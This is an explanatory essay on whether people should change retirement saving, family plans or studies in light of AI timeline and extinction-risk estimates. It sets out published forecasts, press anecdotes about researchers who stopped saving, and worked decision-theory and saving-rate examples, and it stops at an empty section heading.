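# Whether personal life choices should follow one's AI timeline and doom estimates

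## What are AI timelines and doom estimates, and who is changing their life because of them?

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. The full estimate is a probability distribution over years, but people usually give only the median, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level. A doom estimate, or p(doom), is a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. According to the blogger Sean Goedecke, AI researchers have used the abbreviation since about 2010. Some people with short timelines or high doom estimates have stopped saving for retirement, put off having children or left their studies because of these estimates. Others with similar estimates have not changed how they live.

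The level of ability that matters most for private plans is usually transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for good or ill. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI development might go, predicted an even larger impact within a decade. The philosopher Toby Ord defines a similar threshold more precisely, as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

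Forecasters also use many other milestones, so two timelines may be about different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six, ranging from the building of a system with a particular capability, through the point after which human decisions no longer matter, to the death of every person. These could be years apart. The later milestones matter most for a pension, because savings lose their purpose when the economy has changed beyond recognition or the saver is dead. Neither follows directly from a software company replacing its programmers.

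### Two numbers and four outcomes

People often run timelines and doom together, as if expecting AI soon meant expecting to die of it. The two can come apart completely. Take two invented people who are making plans for 2040. One thinks transformative AI has an 85% chance of arriving by then and, if it arrives, a 2% chance of killing everyone. The other puts those chances at 15% and 60%. If a catastrophe would follow soon after arrival, multiplying gives each of them a forecast for 2040:

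| Situation in 2040 | Short timeline, low doom | Long timeline, high doom |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI has not arrived | 15% | 85% |
| It has arrived and people have survived | 83% | 6% |
| Extinction | 2% | 9% |

The person with the short timeline has little reason to fear an early death from AI and good reason to ask whether their profession will exist. The person with the long timeline can plan the years to 2040 more or less as their parents would have. Their trouble comes later: if they give transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2070, their chance of extinction by that date is 36%. (The sum treats doom as the same whenever AI arrives, which real forecasters often deny. Kokotajlo, by one account, is much less pessimistic about superintelligence built after 2030 than before.)

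The middle row of the table covers two very different lives, so it needs splitting. That leaves four outcomes.

In an *ordinary* future, AI is one more technology, and wages, pensions and qualifications mean roughly what they do now throughout the period someone is planning for. In an *abundant* future, AI makes goods and services so cheap that private savings hardly matter. In a *disrupted* future, people survive but wages or institutions fail. Many people who build AI take this outcome seriously. In a set of interviews that Zershaaneh Qureshi describes, almost every AI researcher had no advice for an average 17-year-old and doubted that many jobs would be left, and some spoke of a "permanent underclass". The fourth outcome is *extinction*. A doom estimate is roughly the probability of extinction, and it doesn't show how the remaining probability divides among the other three outcomes.

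### Why a single year misleads

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the first-named author of *AI 2027*, is probably the best-known holder of a short timeline. In early 2026, he considered 2028 the most likely single year for the arrival of AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030. His 80% interval, which excludes the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some year after 2050.

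Ord, who reported these figures, also grouped them by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for all later terms combined. Anyone who planned only for the most likely term would have been planning for something Kokotajlo thought would probably not happen.

Ord thinks nearly everyone should have a broad timeline. Informed people disagree by decades, so holding a narrow range means assuming that most of one's equally able peers have misread the evidence. Forecasters who show a full distribution generally turn out to be unsure too. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. He also worries that when people name a single year, listeners take it as a deadline and dismiss the whole concern once it has passed. *AI 2027* ran into a similar problem, and in November 2025 its authors added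 a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were later.

How broad a forecast should be is harder to say. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep for coding than its human software engineers. All three gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by the first half of 2027. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that it would arrive by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. Their 90% dates span forty years, even though they are colleagues who work with the same model. Kokotajlo's range of little more than three years is not broad in Ord's sense, although this milestone is much easier to reach than Ord's.

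### What has moved since, and where forecasts stand

Kokotajlo's team has moved its dates both later and earlier. By January 2026 it had pushed autonomous coding back to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 and made their medians for expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027.

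The largest jump came on 10 November. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. All the authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. At the start of the year, Kokotajlo had given a 27% chance of reaching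 essentially the same milestone by 2028.

The team wrote the update in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They also assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development, so anyone who expects governments or companies to do so would have a later timeline than the update gives.

Other forecasts from the second half of 2026 spread widely around it:

- Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows progress, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.
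- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects artificial general intelligence, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*.
- Mowshowitz, writing on 18 November, puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He complains that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.
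- Ege Erdil, who holds one of the longer timelines in this circle, gives about 20% to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives the same event more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Both sets of figures come from a debate of 27 November that Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published.

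The longer timelines have changed too. Erdil's earlier median, for the automation of remote work alone, was 2045. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that superforecasters, the public, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had expected slightly faster progress. These errors are some reason to move a timeline earlier, but they are not evidence about doom, because there is no outcome yet to compare a doom estimate with.

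How much the spread in timelines matters depends on the decision. It matters to a student who will graduate in 2031 whether Kokotajlo's or Erdil's estimate is closer to correct, but it mostly doesn't matter to a 30-year-old with a pension, because even Erdil's median falls when that person is 44, long before retirement. For the pension, the disagreement over which of the four outcomes follows is more important.

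Published doom estimates are fewer and harder to compare than timelines. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, but gives no date. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, thinks extinction within the next decade is more likely than not, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026). Soares's estimate is more alarming for anyone with a mortgage, because it places a similar probability within ten years.

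### Who has acted on such a forecast

Soares is also the most widely reported example of someone living by his estimate. In October 2026 he told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, that he still had a 401(k), the standard American workplace retirement account, from his time at Google. "I haven't contributed for a decade," he said, as quoted in TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026). He added that he did not think the catastrophe was inevitable and that he was doing all he could to prevent it.

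Press accounts tend to simplify this. The headline of *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Soares as "so sure" everyone will die, but he puts the probability at somewhat over one half. Soares stopped saving for retirement around 2016, so his present estimate for the next ten years cannot be why he stopped, and the world did not end in the decade since.

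*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in *The Atlantic*, had reported his choice a year earlier, along with a similar remark by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw on retirement money, provided people were still around. That remark covers at least two of the four outcomes, and retirement savings as people now understand them look doubtful in both.

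The richest collection of cases is Rob Price's August 2025 Business Insider article, *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker*. In October 2026, the Chinese blog 不懂经 published a translation of it in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*. People in China were actively discussing social-insurance contributions at the time.

Kokotajlo stopped saving for retirement in 2020, aged 28, and told Price that he planned to have less money each year than the year before. He said he knew many other AI researchers who were doing the same. His own forecast makes this choice less obvious than it sounds, because in early 2026 he still gave more than a 10% chance that expert-level AI would not arrive until after 2050, when he will be about 58. (Whether a chance of that size is worth saving for is a matter of arithmetic, covered under money.) Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, has also stopped saving for retirement. He finds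 it hard to imagine the money sitting in an account until he is 60, given how different he expects the world to be by then, a reason that doesn't depend on anyone dying.

Other people in the article changed far more than their savings rate. A safety researcher whom Price calls "Henry" saw about a 50% chance that AI would become powerful enough within a few years to threaten humanity's existence, which is a weaker claim than a 50% chance of extinction. He had sworn off dating to work, gave a third of his income to AI safety non-profits, and was putting together a shelter against engineered pathogens for under $10,000, including three years of food. Aella, a sex researcher and sex worker with a large online following, was running down her savings, exercising less, trying drugs she once would have avoided, and freezing many eggs. Holly Elmore, executive director of the protest group PauseAI,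 divorced partly because she and her husband, Ronny Fernandez, disagreed about how to campaign.

Of the people in the article, Fernandez most resembles the long-timeline, high-doom person in the table above. He thinks smarter-than-human AI will quite likely kill nearly everyone, or do something worse, but over decades.

Those who feared disruption more than death did the reverse of Kokotajlo and tried to build wealth. Haroon Choudery, who runs an AI start-up and whose father drove a taxi after the family emigrated from Pakistan, saw the next few years as his last chance to make money for his children before it became too hard to move up in society. A pseudonymous cryptocurrency writer warned that families who failed to get rich in time might become a kind of peasantry. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts the grand predictions altogether, but he had also increased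 his savings because of the uncertainty.

At a London party in the summer of 2022, an alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems do what people intend) told another guest that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into their pension, despite the tax advantages, because they all doubted they would need the money. The guest later wrote this down from memory. When the account appeared online, several readers from the AI safety community replied that they were still paying into their pensions, and one had come to regret every contribution.

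Elon Musk reaches the same conclusion as Soares from the opposite forecast. "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," he said on a podcast in January 2026. "It won't matter." *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that Musk, who described himself as more optimistic than most, expects AI and robotics to remove scarcity, so that living standards no longer depend on wages or savings. But according to TechSpot, he also predicted a 10 to 20% chance that AI seizes control, before the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave the same estimate. His advice on saving assumes abundance. If AI brings disruption instead, following that advice could ruin anyone without his fortune, and only 55% of US adults have three months' expenses set aside, according to Federal Reserve figures that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites.

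All of these are anecdotes, and journalists picked most of them because they were striking. AI researchers who think doom is likely but still pay into a pension every month rarely make headlines. Some people also hide what they do. Henry, for example, asked for a pseudonym because of the stigma attached to "preppers". No survey has yet turned up that measures how many people, even among AI researchers, have changed their savings, family plans or studies because of an AI forecast, so there is no figure to support Kokotajlo's "many".

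## How should a forecast of catastrophe enter a personal decision?

A decision depends on how good each option would be in each of the four outcomes, as well as on a timeline or doom estimate. Decision theorists usually combine the two by calculating an expected value. For each option, they multiply its value in each outcome by the probability of that outcome and add up the results. By this method, the best option is the one with the highest total.

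A hypothetical 30-year-old has a few thousand pounds to spare this year. She can pay it into a pension she cannot touch until old age, put it in an ordinary savings account, or spend it on a long trip now. The scores below represent how much each use would add to her life as a whole.

| Use of the money | Ordinary | Abundant | Disrupted | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked pension | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
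| Savings account | 8 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Trip now | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The pension has a tax advantage, so it scores highest in an ordinary future. In a disrupted future she may lose her income at 45 and need money she can withdraw, so the savings account scores 12 there. In an abundant future she has plenty of money anyway. The trip is over before any of this happens, so it is worth 4 in every future.

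Suppose three people share these scores and a doom estimate of 20%, and differ only in how they divide the other 80%.

| Forecast: ordinary / abundant / disrupted / extinction | Pension | Savings | Trip | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 15 / 5 / 20% | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4 | Pension |
| 30 / 30 / 20 / 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4 | Savings |
| 10 / 60 / 10 / 20% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4 | Trip |

All three would give the same answer if someone asked for their p(doom), yet each should do something different with the money.

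The scores matter as much as the probabilities. Suppose the only possible futures are an ordinary one and extinction. With the pension at 10 and the trip at 4, the pension is the better choice until the chance of extinction passes 60%. But if the trip is her last chance to travel with a dying parent, she might score it at 9, and then the trip is the better choice at any chance of extinction above 10%. A doom estimate of 50%, like Geoffrey Irving's, would easily justify giving up the pension for the trip with her parent, but not for an ordinary holiday.

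Only the differences between options matter in a decision. If someone is choosing between two pension providers, extinction would make both pensions worthless, so their doom estimate doesn't affect the choice, even if it is 99%.

### Rich or dead

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting dangerous pathogens, has used this kind of reasoning to defend living more or less normally. In *Personal AI Planning* (November 2024), he wrote that AI could bring serious changes within two to five years. He planned for them at work, but in his personal life he was saving for retirement, booking dance gigs a year or more ahead and raising his children for something like "the world of the recent past".

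His defence was that most futures with extremely capable AI are either very good or very bad. If everyone ends up rich or dead, it won't matter much whether he saved, invested or raised his children with more foresight. His private choices matter most in futures where AI turns out to be perhaps only as important as the internet, so he should plan for those.

In the table's terms, Kaufman claims that every option scores about the same in the abundant and extinction columns. If he is right, he can ignore those columns however probable they are, so the argument works for pessimists too. In November 2026, Ustice, a commenter on *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026), argued similarly that even someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years should plan for surviving, because a survivor would have decades left to live.

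But the trip scores 4 under extinction and the pension scores nothing, because a catastrophe in 2035 does not undo a holiday taken in 2027. A saver gives up something now whatever happens, but benefits only in some futures. Kaufman's argument is sound for choices between options that involve the same sacrifice before the catastrophe, such as which of two equally pleasant hobbies to encourage in a child. It is weaker for choices that mean giving up enjoyment now.

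The prospect of abundance should also affect the decision, because people who expect to be much richer later will gain less from an extra pound then than they would today. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) applies this standard economic principle to AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), who studied how expectations about AI should affect interest rates, conclude that people who expect either rapid growth or extinction will save less. So the two futures that Kaufman sets aside both favour spending now.

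Savings could instead be very valuable in an abundant future, though this view rests on speculation about what would happen to them. In a discussion under *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, one reader suggested that resources held after the transition might matter for millions of years, in which case almost nothing on sale today would be worth a tiny fraction of them. The reader also thought money might become worthless, and couldn't say whether a friend should take a trip to Italy. The zeros in the abundant column are guesses, and someone who replaces them with a large number should save heavily.

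"Rich, or dead" also leaves out the disrupted future, in which preparation may matter more than it does in an ordinary one. In *The Theory of Interest* (1930), the economist Irving Fisher called the chance of death the most important rational factor making people impatient. But he wrote that people who feel sure of their income now and fear for it later have reason to save, "to lay up for a rainy day". An AI forecast includes both the risk of death and the risk of losing income, so it gives people a reason to spend sooner and a reason to save more.

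Modern models of AI reproduce the conflict. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI takes over work and that each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, which gives households a strong motive to accumulate wealth beforehand. In a later paper by the same economist, described in The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher*, people who live on wages and cannot buy risky assets save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". An economy can also grow rich while a particular family does not. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a jump in total consumption in which the typical household's share shrinks, and the household can't fully protect itself because some AI stocks are not for sale to the public.

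A young doctor in India combined Kaufman's reasoning with this fear. Replying to *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, the doctor thought they would more likely than not be dead by some point in their forties. In their view, a fast arrival of AI would either fix everything or kill everyone, and they saw no way to influence which. So they planned for a slower arrival, which they considered less likely than not. It would bring years of mass unemployment in a country that could not afford to support the people who lost their jobs. To prepare, the doctor planned to save carefully, emigrate soon and avoid specialist training that takes more than ten years.

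Kaufman listed exceptions to his argument, including career choice, the timing of children and money that would be hard to get back. He had also become a little more willing to put up with problems in his wrists and other joints, because he expected medicine to improve faster than it had recently. In each case, his choice would make a difference even if AI turned out to be very powerful.

### Playing to one's outs

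People sometimes confuse Kaufman's argument with the advice to "play to your outs", which comes from card games. An out is a card that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind should identify those cards and play as though one were coming, even if it probably isn't. Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) recommended this attitude to people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. It replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who had written that humanity was almost certainly doomed and should aim to "die with dignity". Ladish thought both phrases described the same strategy but that his would motivate people more.

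Kaufman and Ladish both tell people to concentrate on futures where their choices can make a difference. Ladish is talking about preventing the catastrophe, while Kaufman takes its probability as given and asks what is left for a private person to decide. For example, someone who works eighty hours a week on AI safety is trying to prevent the catastrophe, while someone who keeps paying into a pension is only preparing for the possibility that things turn out well without their help.

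The card-game advice also works only because a lost game is worth nothing, however well it was played, whereas a life that ends at 40 is still worth a great deal, and more if the years were good. A losing player can therefore gamble everything on the one card without giving up anything of value. Giving up good years of life for a small chance of a better result may still be right, particularly if other people's lives depend on it, but the decision needs to account for the value of the years lost.

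Several readers warned Ladish that people do not know their outs as a card player does. One objected that a person who repeatedly plans for whichever future suits a favourite plan will soon be "living in a fantasy world", and Ladish had given a similar warning himself. Another pointed out that if one of the outs is that the next few turns go less badly than expected, sensible ordinary play will usually work better than a gamble. That out matters most for private decisions, because the forecast may be wrong, and people would then need mostly the same things they would have needed anyway.

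### How much to save when survival is uncertain

The payoff table treats a decision as all or nothing, but most people can save a bit less without stopping. To see how much less, suppose that someone has 100 to divide between spending now (c0) and saving for later (c1). The survival probability, S, is the chance that they are alive later and their money still has value. They earn no interest, and the risk itself is their only reason to prefer spending sooner.

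The answer depends on how quickly the value of extra spending falls as a person spends more. Economists describe this with a number, γ (gamma), by assuming that one more pound is worth c^(−γ) to someone who is already spending c. Doubling a person's spending then halves the value of the next pound if γ = 1, and cuts it to an eighth if γ = 3.

The best plan is the one where moving a pound in either direction would gain nothing. A pound spent now is worth c0^(−γ). A pound saved is worth c1^(−γ), but only if the person survives, so its expected worth is S × c1^(−γ). Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

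c1/c0 = S^(1/γ)

With 100 to divide, the amounts saved are:

| Survival probability S | Saved if γ = 1 | Saved if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 47 | 49 |
| 50% | 33 | 44 |
| 10% | 9 | 32 |
| 1% | 1 | 18 |

With γ = 3, a 50% chance of survival lowers saving only from 50 to 44, because someone with a high γ dreads being poor in old age enough to save for it even if they may not reach it. Cutting saving in strict proportion to S, roughly the rule of thumb for pensions in Denkenberger's *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, would mean saving 25 at a survival probability of 50% and 5 at 10%, both less than any amount in the corresponding rows. So plans should follow the forecast, but often less than proportionally.

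This is often true but not always, since for a person with γ = 0.5, a survival probability of 50% reduces saving all the way to 20. Economic models more commonly assume a γ of 1 or higher, as *Hedging the Singularity* does.

The same calculations also give the loss from choosing the wrong plan, measured as an equivalent cut in spending in both periods. If S is 50%, someone who ignores the forecast and still saves 50 loses as much as they would from a cut of about 5% (γ = 1) or 2% (γ = 3). If they save only 5, the loss is equivalent to a cut of 33% or 83%. At moderate levels of risk, then, a person loses fairly little by living as though nothing were going to happen. They lose much more when survival is unlikely. At S = 10%, still saving 50 is as bad as a spending cut of 32% or 16%.

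These figures assume that the person will have only savings to live on later. Suppose instead that in an ordinary future a state pension or part-time wage will provide 50 in the later period, and let γ = 1. With no AI risk, this person saves 25. If there is a 40% chance that savings turn out to be useless, through extinction or abundance, and a 60% chance of an ordinary future, saving falls to about 6. If that 60% is split evenly between an ordinary future and a disrupted one in which the other income vanishes, saving rises to 29.

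That is more than the person would save if they had never heard of AI, despite a 40% chance that all of it will be wasted. Telling a friend to stop saving because "it probably won't matter" may be bad advice even if the savings probably won't matter.

### From two periods to thirty years

For a plan that runs over many years, the risk is easier to handle as a hazard rate, the chance per year that the catastrophe happens given that it hasn't happened yet. The standard treatment of an uncertain lifetime goes back to *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965), which weights the value of spending at each future date by the probability of being alive then. *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models* (Bommier, 2007) explains that people should therefore discount the future each year by the hazard rate plus whatever impatience they would have felt anyway.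 A 3% yearly risk of death has the same effect on a plan as being 3 percentage points more impatient.

Even a small yearly risk of catastrophe adds up quickly. At 3% a year, the chance of surviving 30 years is 40%, and at 10% a year it is 4%. For comparison, an illustrative formula for ordinary human ageing in Milevsky's *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality* (2011) puts the yearly risk of death at 0.8% at age 65, 3% at about 77 and 10% at about 89. So a 30-year-old who believes the yearly risk of catastrophe is 10% should think about money in the distant future somewhat as a person of nearly 90 does.

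Someone with γ = 3 who applies the saving rule year by year would plan to spend 74% as much in year 30 as today if the annual hazard is 3%, and 35% as much if it is 10%. If γ = 1, the figures equal the survival probabilities, 40% and 4%. Interest works against the hazard, so if savings earn 3% a year after inflation, a 3% hazard cancels the reward for waiting, and the best plan is to spend about the same amount every year.

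Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show that a purely selfish person should add the risk of human extinction to the risk of their own death in this calculation. For a person who cares about their descendants, the risk of ordinary death is a weaker reason to spend, because the money they saved still does some good if their children outlive them. Extinction would kill the children too. In the simplest version of the model, where each generation exactly replaces the last, only the extinction risk affects a family's planning.

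Insurance similarly fails against extinction. A saver facing the ordinary risk of death can buy an annuity, which pays an income for life. Barro and Friedman, in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, assume that people can buy such contracts at fair prices. The money of those who die early then pays for those who live long, so savers get a better return in exchange for the risk of forfeiting their money. Everyone dies together in an extinction, so that risk never produces forfeited money for survivors to share.

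People shouldn't treat a doom estimate as a constant yearly risk that continues forever, because many who fear AI think the danger is concentrated around the time when AI first becomes more capable than people. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years works out at 6.7% a year, and if that rate continued, the chance of surviving 30 years would be only 12.5%. If the danger instead passes after the first ten years, the chance is still 50%. With γ = 1, a person would save 11 out of 100 in the first case and 33 in the second, so the ten-year figure alone isn't enough to decide how much to put in a pension.

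Bommier has a more basic objection to Yaari's method, and it favours spending. Yaari adds up the years of a life separately, so a bad year is equally bad whether or not the rest of the life was good. Bommier thinks people may care about how the years combine. They may most want to avoid a life that is both short and joyless, and they can protect themselves against it by enjoying things early. Someone who feels this way should discount the future by more than the hazard rate, especially if they are very averse to gambling with the length of their life, and should save less than the saving table suggests.

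It's hard to know which of the two models describes people better. Bommier shows that they can predict almost identical behaviour as long as the risk of death stays the same. Their predictions differ when the risk changes, as it does for someone who has just become convinced that AI may kill them. In 2007 he could find no empirical study that had tested Yaari's model by comparing people who faced different risks of death.

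### Choices that can be undone

So far the person has made one plan and kept to it. Most people can change their plans as they learn more, but some choices are harder to reverse than others. Kaufman's solar panels paid a good return, but he thought installing them might have been a mistake, because leaving the money invested would have kept his options open. For the same reason, he said, he might prefer to rent if he didn't already own a home.

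In an invented example, someone has £10,000 to spend on solar panels and sees a 30% chance that AI will transform the economy within three years. Panels bought today will be worth £14,000 to them in an ordinary future, but only £4,000 if AI makes electricity cheap or leaves them suddenly needing cash. If they wait three years and buy only if the world still looks ordinary, the panels will be worth £12,000 to them, because they will have missed some savings on their bills.

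| Choice | Ordinary future (70%) | AI transforms the economy (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy panels now | £14,000 | £4,000 | £11,000 |
| Never buy panels | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Wait, then decide | £12,000 | £10,000 | £11,400 |

Waiting is the better plan, even though buying the panels today beats never buying them. Waiting is worth £1,400 more than ruling panels out for good, and this difference is the option value, the value of keeping the choice open. If the chance of transformation were below 25%, the lost savings on bills would outweigh the benefit of waiting, and the person should buy at once.

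Option value explains why it matters how solid a probability is. If a decision can be made only once and no new evidence will appear, a shaky 50% calls for the same choice as a fair coin. But suppose someone's 50% survival probability is an average of two views, 90% if the sceptics are right and 10% if the pessimists are. With γ = 1, the best amount to save is 47 on the sceptics' view and 9 on the pessimists'. Using the 50% average gives 33, which is too little if the sceptics are right and too much if the pessimists are. If the next few years will show who is right, this person should avoid anything that commits them to one answer.

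A borrowed probability is even less reliable. Someone who takes a figure from Soares or Kokotajlo but can't follow the reasoning can't tell which news should change it, and learns of a revision only when the forecaster publishes one. Someone who installed solar panels because Kokotajlo's team was forecasting later dates in January 2026 would have had second thoughts by April.

One commenter on *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* wrote that a person whose timeline runs from 10 to 200 years, with a peak at 20, should probably do nothing strange for now. They should watch for strong signs that AI is five to ten years away, and switch from long-term saving to enjoying the money only once those signs appear. When another participant asked what such a sign would look like, the commenter had no great answer.

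A serious weakness of waiting is that it helps only if a warning comes while there is still time to act on it. Plenty of news about timelines arrived in 2026, but evidence on whether powerful AI will kill people may not come until it starts killing them. Some options, most clearly having children, also close on their own while a person waits.

Other people in the same discussion had taken smaller steps. One had cut contributions to a 401(k), "money I can't touch for almost four decades", and invested the difference for the nearer future. If AI progress stalls, this person can raise the contributions again, but will have lost some tax relief. Another, who ground their teeth, decided against an uncomfortable mouth guard because the damage was years away. Forgoing the guard is harder to reverse than cutting the contributions, though it sounds more trivial, because tooth enamel does not grow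 back.

### What high confidence would justify

This arithmetic does not justify an ordinary way of life at every level of risk. *You can't really bet on doom* describes the extreme case, in which someone who thinks doom is literally inevitable may as well empty their pension, remortgage the house and spend the next five years enjoying themselves. The saving rule gives the same answer when S is zero.

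People can have good reason to make large changes without being certain or expecting extinction. In the two-period example, saving falls to less than half its normal level once S, the chance that savings will still be useful, drops below 33% if γ = 1, or below about 4% if γ = 3. Abundance and extinction both lower S, so Musk and a convinced pessimist are in much the same position in this calculation. A person who sees an 85% chance of abundance and a 5% chance of extinction has the same S, 10%, as one who sees a 90% chance of extinction.

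Later income from another source strengthens the case for saving less. Suppose the person with γ = 1 will have 50 later in an ordinary future, whether or not they save, and leave out the disrupted outcome. If S is 50%, the best amount to save is zero. On these assumptions, someone with Soares's present doom estimate and an existing pension could reasonably add nothing to it. If S is 10%, the person should borrow 36 against the later income, if a lender will agree. The changes are much smaller with γ = 3, where the person should save 16 when S is 50% and borrow about 2 when it is 10%.

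High confidence in an early catastrophe also weakens the argument for waiting for better evidence. A three-year wait takes up a small part of a normal lifespan, but more than half the time left to someone who will probably die in five years.

Few people may be justified in that much confidence, since forecasters who work together on the same model put their 90% dates forty years apart. But doubt about the forecast is not by itself a reason to assume that life will go on as normal. If the person with the later income plans for an S of 10% and the truth is 50%, the mistake is as bad as a 20% cut in spending. If they plan for 50% and the truth is 10%, it is as bad as a 15% cut. The two errors are similarly bad because the later income prevents real poverty. The result is very different for someone without that income, who would have nothing to live on if they spent everything and then survived.

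## What does a normal life cost if catastrophe comes?

Someone who ignores a correct forecast of catastrophe ends up with unspent savings. But savings are a small part of a life, and several people who take AI risk seriously think that living the rest of it normally sacrifices very little if the catastrophe comes. They conclude that even a pessimist should live a normal life.

Their argument treats a normal life as cheap insurance. The premium is whatever the person turns out to have missed, if catastrophe comes, by living normally until then. The payout is everything they still have if it doesn't come. The argument has three premises:

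- People enjoy most of what makes a normal life good as it happens. A good evening with friends in 2027 is still a good evening if everyone dies in 2030.
- Drastic alternatives soon bring diminishing returns. The first month of living as if there were no tomorrow may beat an ordinary month, but the twentieth probably won't.
- Being wrong is expensive. Someone who neglects their friends, health and work and then survives may have to manage without them for decades.

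Suppose living a normal life would leave someone worse off by c if catastrophe came, and abandoning it would leave them worse off by L if they survived. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the normal life is better when p × c is less than (1 − p) × L, which means when p is below L/(L + c). That limit is 90% if L is nine times c, and 50% if they are equal.

A normal life could turn out better than living for the moment even if catastrophe comes. Suppose a normal year is worth 10, while a year of living for the moment is worth 12 at first, 10 the second time and 8 every year after that. After three years, both lives total 30. After five, the normal life is ahead by 50 to 46, so if catastrophe came then, it would have been the better choice even for someone who knew the date in advance.

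### "Normal Life is Worth Living"

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued at length in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) that "Normal Life is Worth Living" even for someone who thinks doom is very likely and fairly near.

One of his reasons is that a normal future could still happen, but most of the others concern the present, so they apply even if catastrophe comes when predicted. People who aren't ready for a normal future will find this stressful now and will find it harder to relate to others. Their families and colleagues will mind too. People who have given up a great deal because of a forecast will also find it harder to admit that it was wrong.

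Mowshowitz also thinks there is no good way to trade a lot of well-being in a normal future for a lot of enjoyment in a short one. Spending sooner can help a little, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Even the most extreme timelines he had seen, with a high chance of doom within a decade, left enough time for people to face the consequences.

When Mowshowitz wrote this, he thought it plausible that AI would stall, or that regulation would keep it from changing very much. When readers later asked for an update, he agreed that the essay needed one and no longer endorsed quite all of it, but its core messages still seemed true to him even though AI was further along. Shorter timelines make a normal future less likely, but they weaken his other reasons less, because stress and strained friendships take only months to develop. His argument is much weaker for someone who expects catastrophe within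 weeks.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI alignment at OpenAI, offered young readers similar advice in *You will be OK*. He wrote that if there is a chance X of doom that they can't control, they should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. He advised them to take sensible precautions, as they do by wearing a seat belt, and then stop thinking about the danger. On 1 January 2026 he added that the title was partly a prediction and partly a working hypothesis to live by, not a guarantee.

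This is reasonable advice about worrying. As a rule for making choices, it has the same gap as Jeff Kaufman's "rich or dead" argument, because people who can't change X can still change how much they enjoy their lives before it happens.

One reader, who works at MIRI, complained instead that people setting up an adult life for the first time have no default to return to and can't rely on experts who disagree this much. A 45-year-old with a job and a circle of friends knows what "keep your normal life" means, but a 19-year-old still has to decide what counts as normal.

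### Darts and the atomic bomb

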